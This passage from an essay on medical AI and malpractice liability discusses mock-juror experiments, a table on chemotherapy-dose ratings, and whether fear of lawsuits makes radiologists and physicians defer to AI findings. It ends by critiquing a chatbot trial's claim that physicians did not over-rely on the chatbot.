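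Double reading therefore seems to remove most of the legal penalty for disagreeing with the AI, at least in this scenario, but the patient suffered the same injury in both versions. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, the researchers expect double reading to take longer but to reduce automation bias and improve accuracy. They did not test this. The veterinary radiologists who gave a provisional diagnosis first rarely changed it afterwards, so double reading might instead make it easier to defend ignoring correct advice.

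The participants were mock jurors who read a short description online, and the experiment covered only a case in which the AI was right. Jurors might be less forgiving of a radiologist who found the bleeding on her first reading and then withdrew that finding because the AI disagreed.

### Whether fear of lawsuits encourages deference

A radiologist who knows how jurors react has a reason to accept the AI's positive findings even when she doubts them. Accepting a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary test, but a jury may hold it against her if she rejects a correct finding. Fear of lawsuits should therefore increase commission errors and lower specificity. Natale's *Defensive medicine in the era of artificial intelligence* similarly warns that AI may lead doctors to order unnecessary tests to protect themselves. A radiologist has less reason to defer to negative results, since in the Brown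 experiment an AI that also missed the bleeding lowered the share of jurors siding with the patient by only about six percentage points.

Agreeing with an AI also seems to protect doctors when they make treatment decisions. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 2,808 people in the United States and Germany to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after chemotherapy. The German sample included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas American courts commonly leave the decision to juries. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. We can rearrange the results to compare doctors who gave the same dose.

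| Participants | Dose given | Rating when the AI recommended that dose | Rating when the AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| US public | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| German physicians | Nonstandard | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German public | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| German public | Nonstandard | 4.80 | 4.73 |

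In every row, the doctor got a higher rating when the AI had recommended what she did. The differences were modest, at less than one point on the scale, and four of the six were statistically significant. The American results match those in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

In a survey of breast radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. The paper also reports that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the patient's images, where a lawyer could find them.

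There is much less evidence that this worry changes diagnoses. The 2023 chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues gave only a slight hint that radiologists defer more when the AI's results stay on file. In Liu and Wu's experiment, full responsibility did not make physicians noticeably more or less accurate. A threat of real legal action might affect physicians more than a statement on a screen. Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong, or recording a first reading, should weaken the incentive to defer, but the juror experiments did not measure what radiologists would do.

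### The lack of tests in practice

Researchers have tested the traffic light, the calibration question and the reminders about responsibility only on written cases. The evidence on whether double reading offers legal protection comes from a hypothetical lawsuit. The autism study used real children's records, but the participants' decisions did not affect those children. The evidence for withholding some predictions or requiring a first judgement also comes from experiments and simulations.

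*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in working clinics, looked for over-reliance but did not test a remedy. The researchers compared the notes of physicians who had help from a chatbot called PreA with those of physicians who did not. A computer program could not reliably tell the two sets apart, and the notes did not differ significantly in any of five areas, including diagnosis and treatment plans. The researchers call this compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's output.

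That conclusion is too strong. If physicians had copied a wrong suggestion in a few cases, a comparison of whole groups of notes could easily have missed it. Similar notes could also mean that physicians ignored the chatbot, including when it was right.
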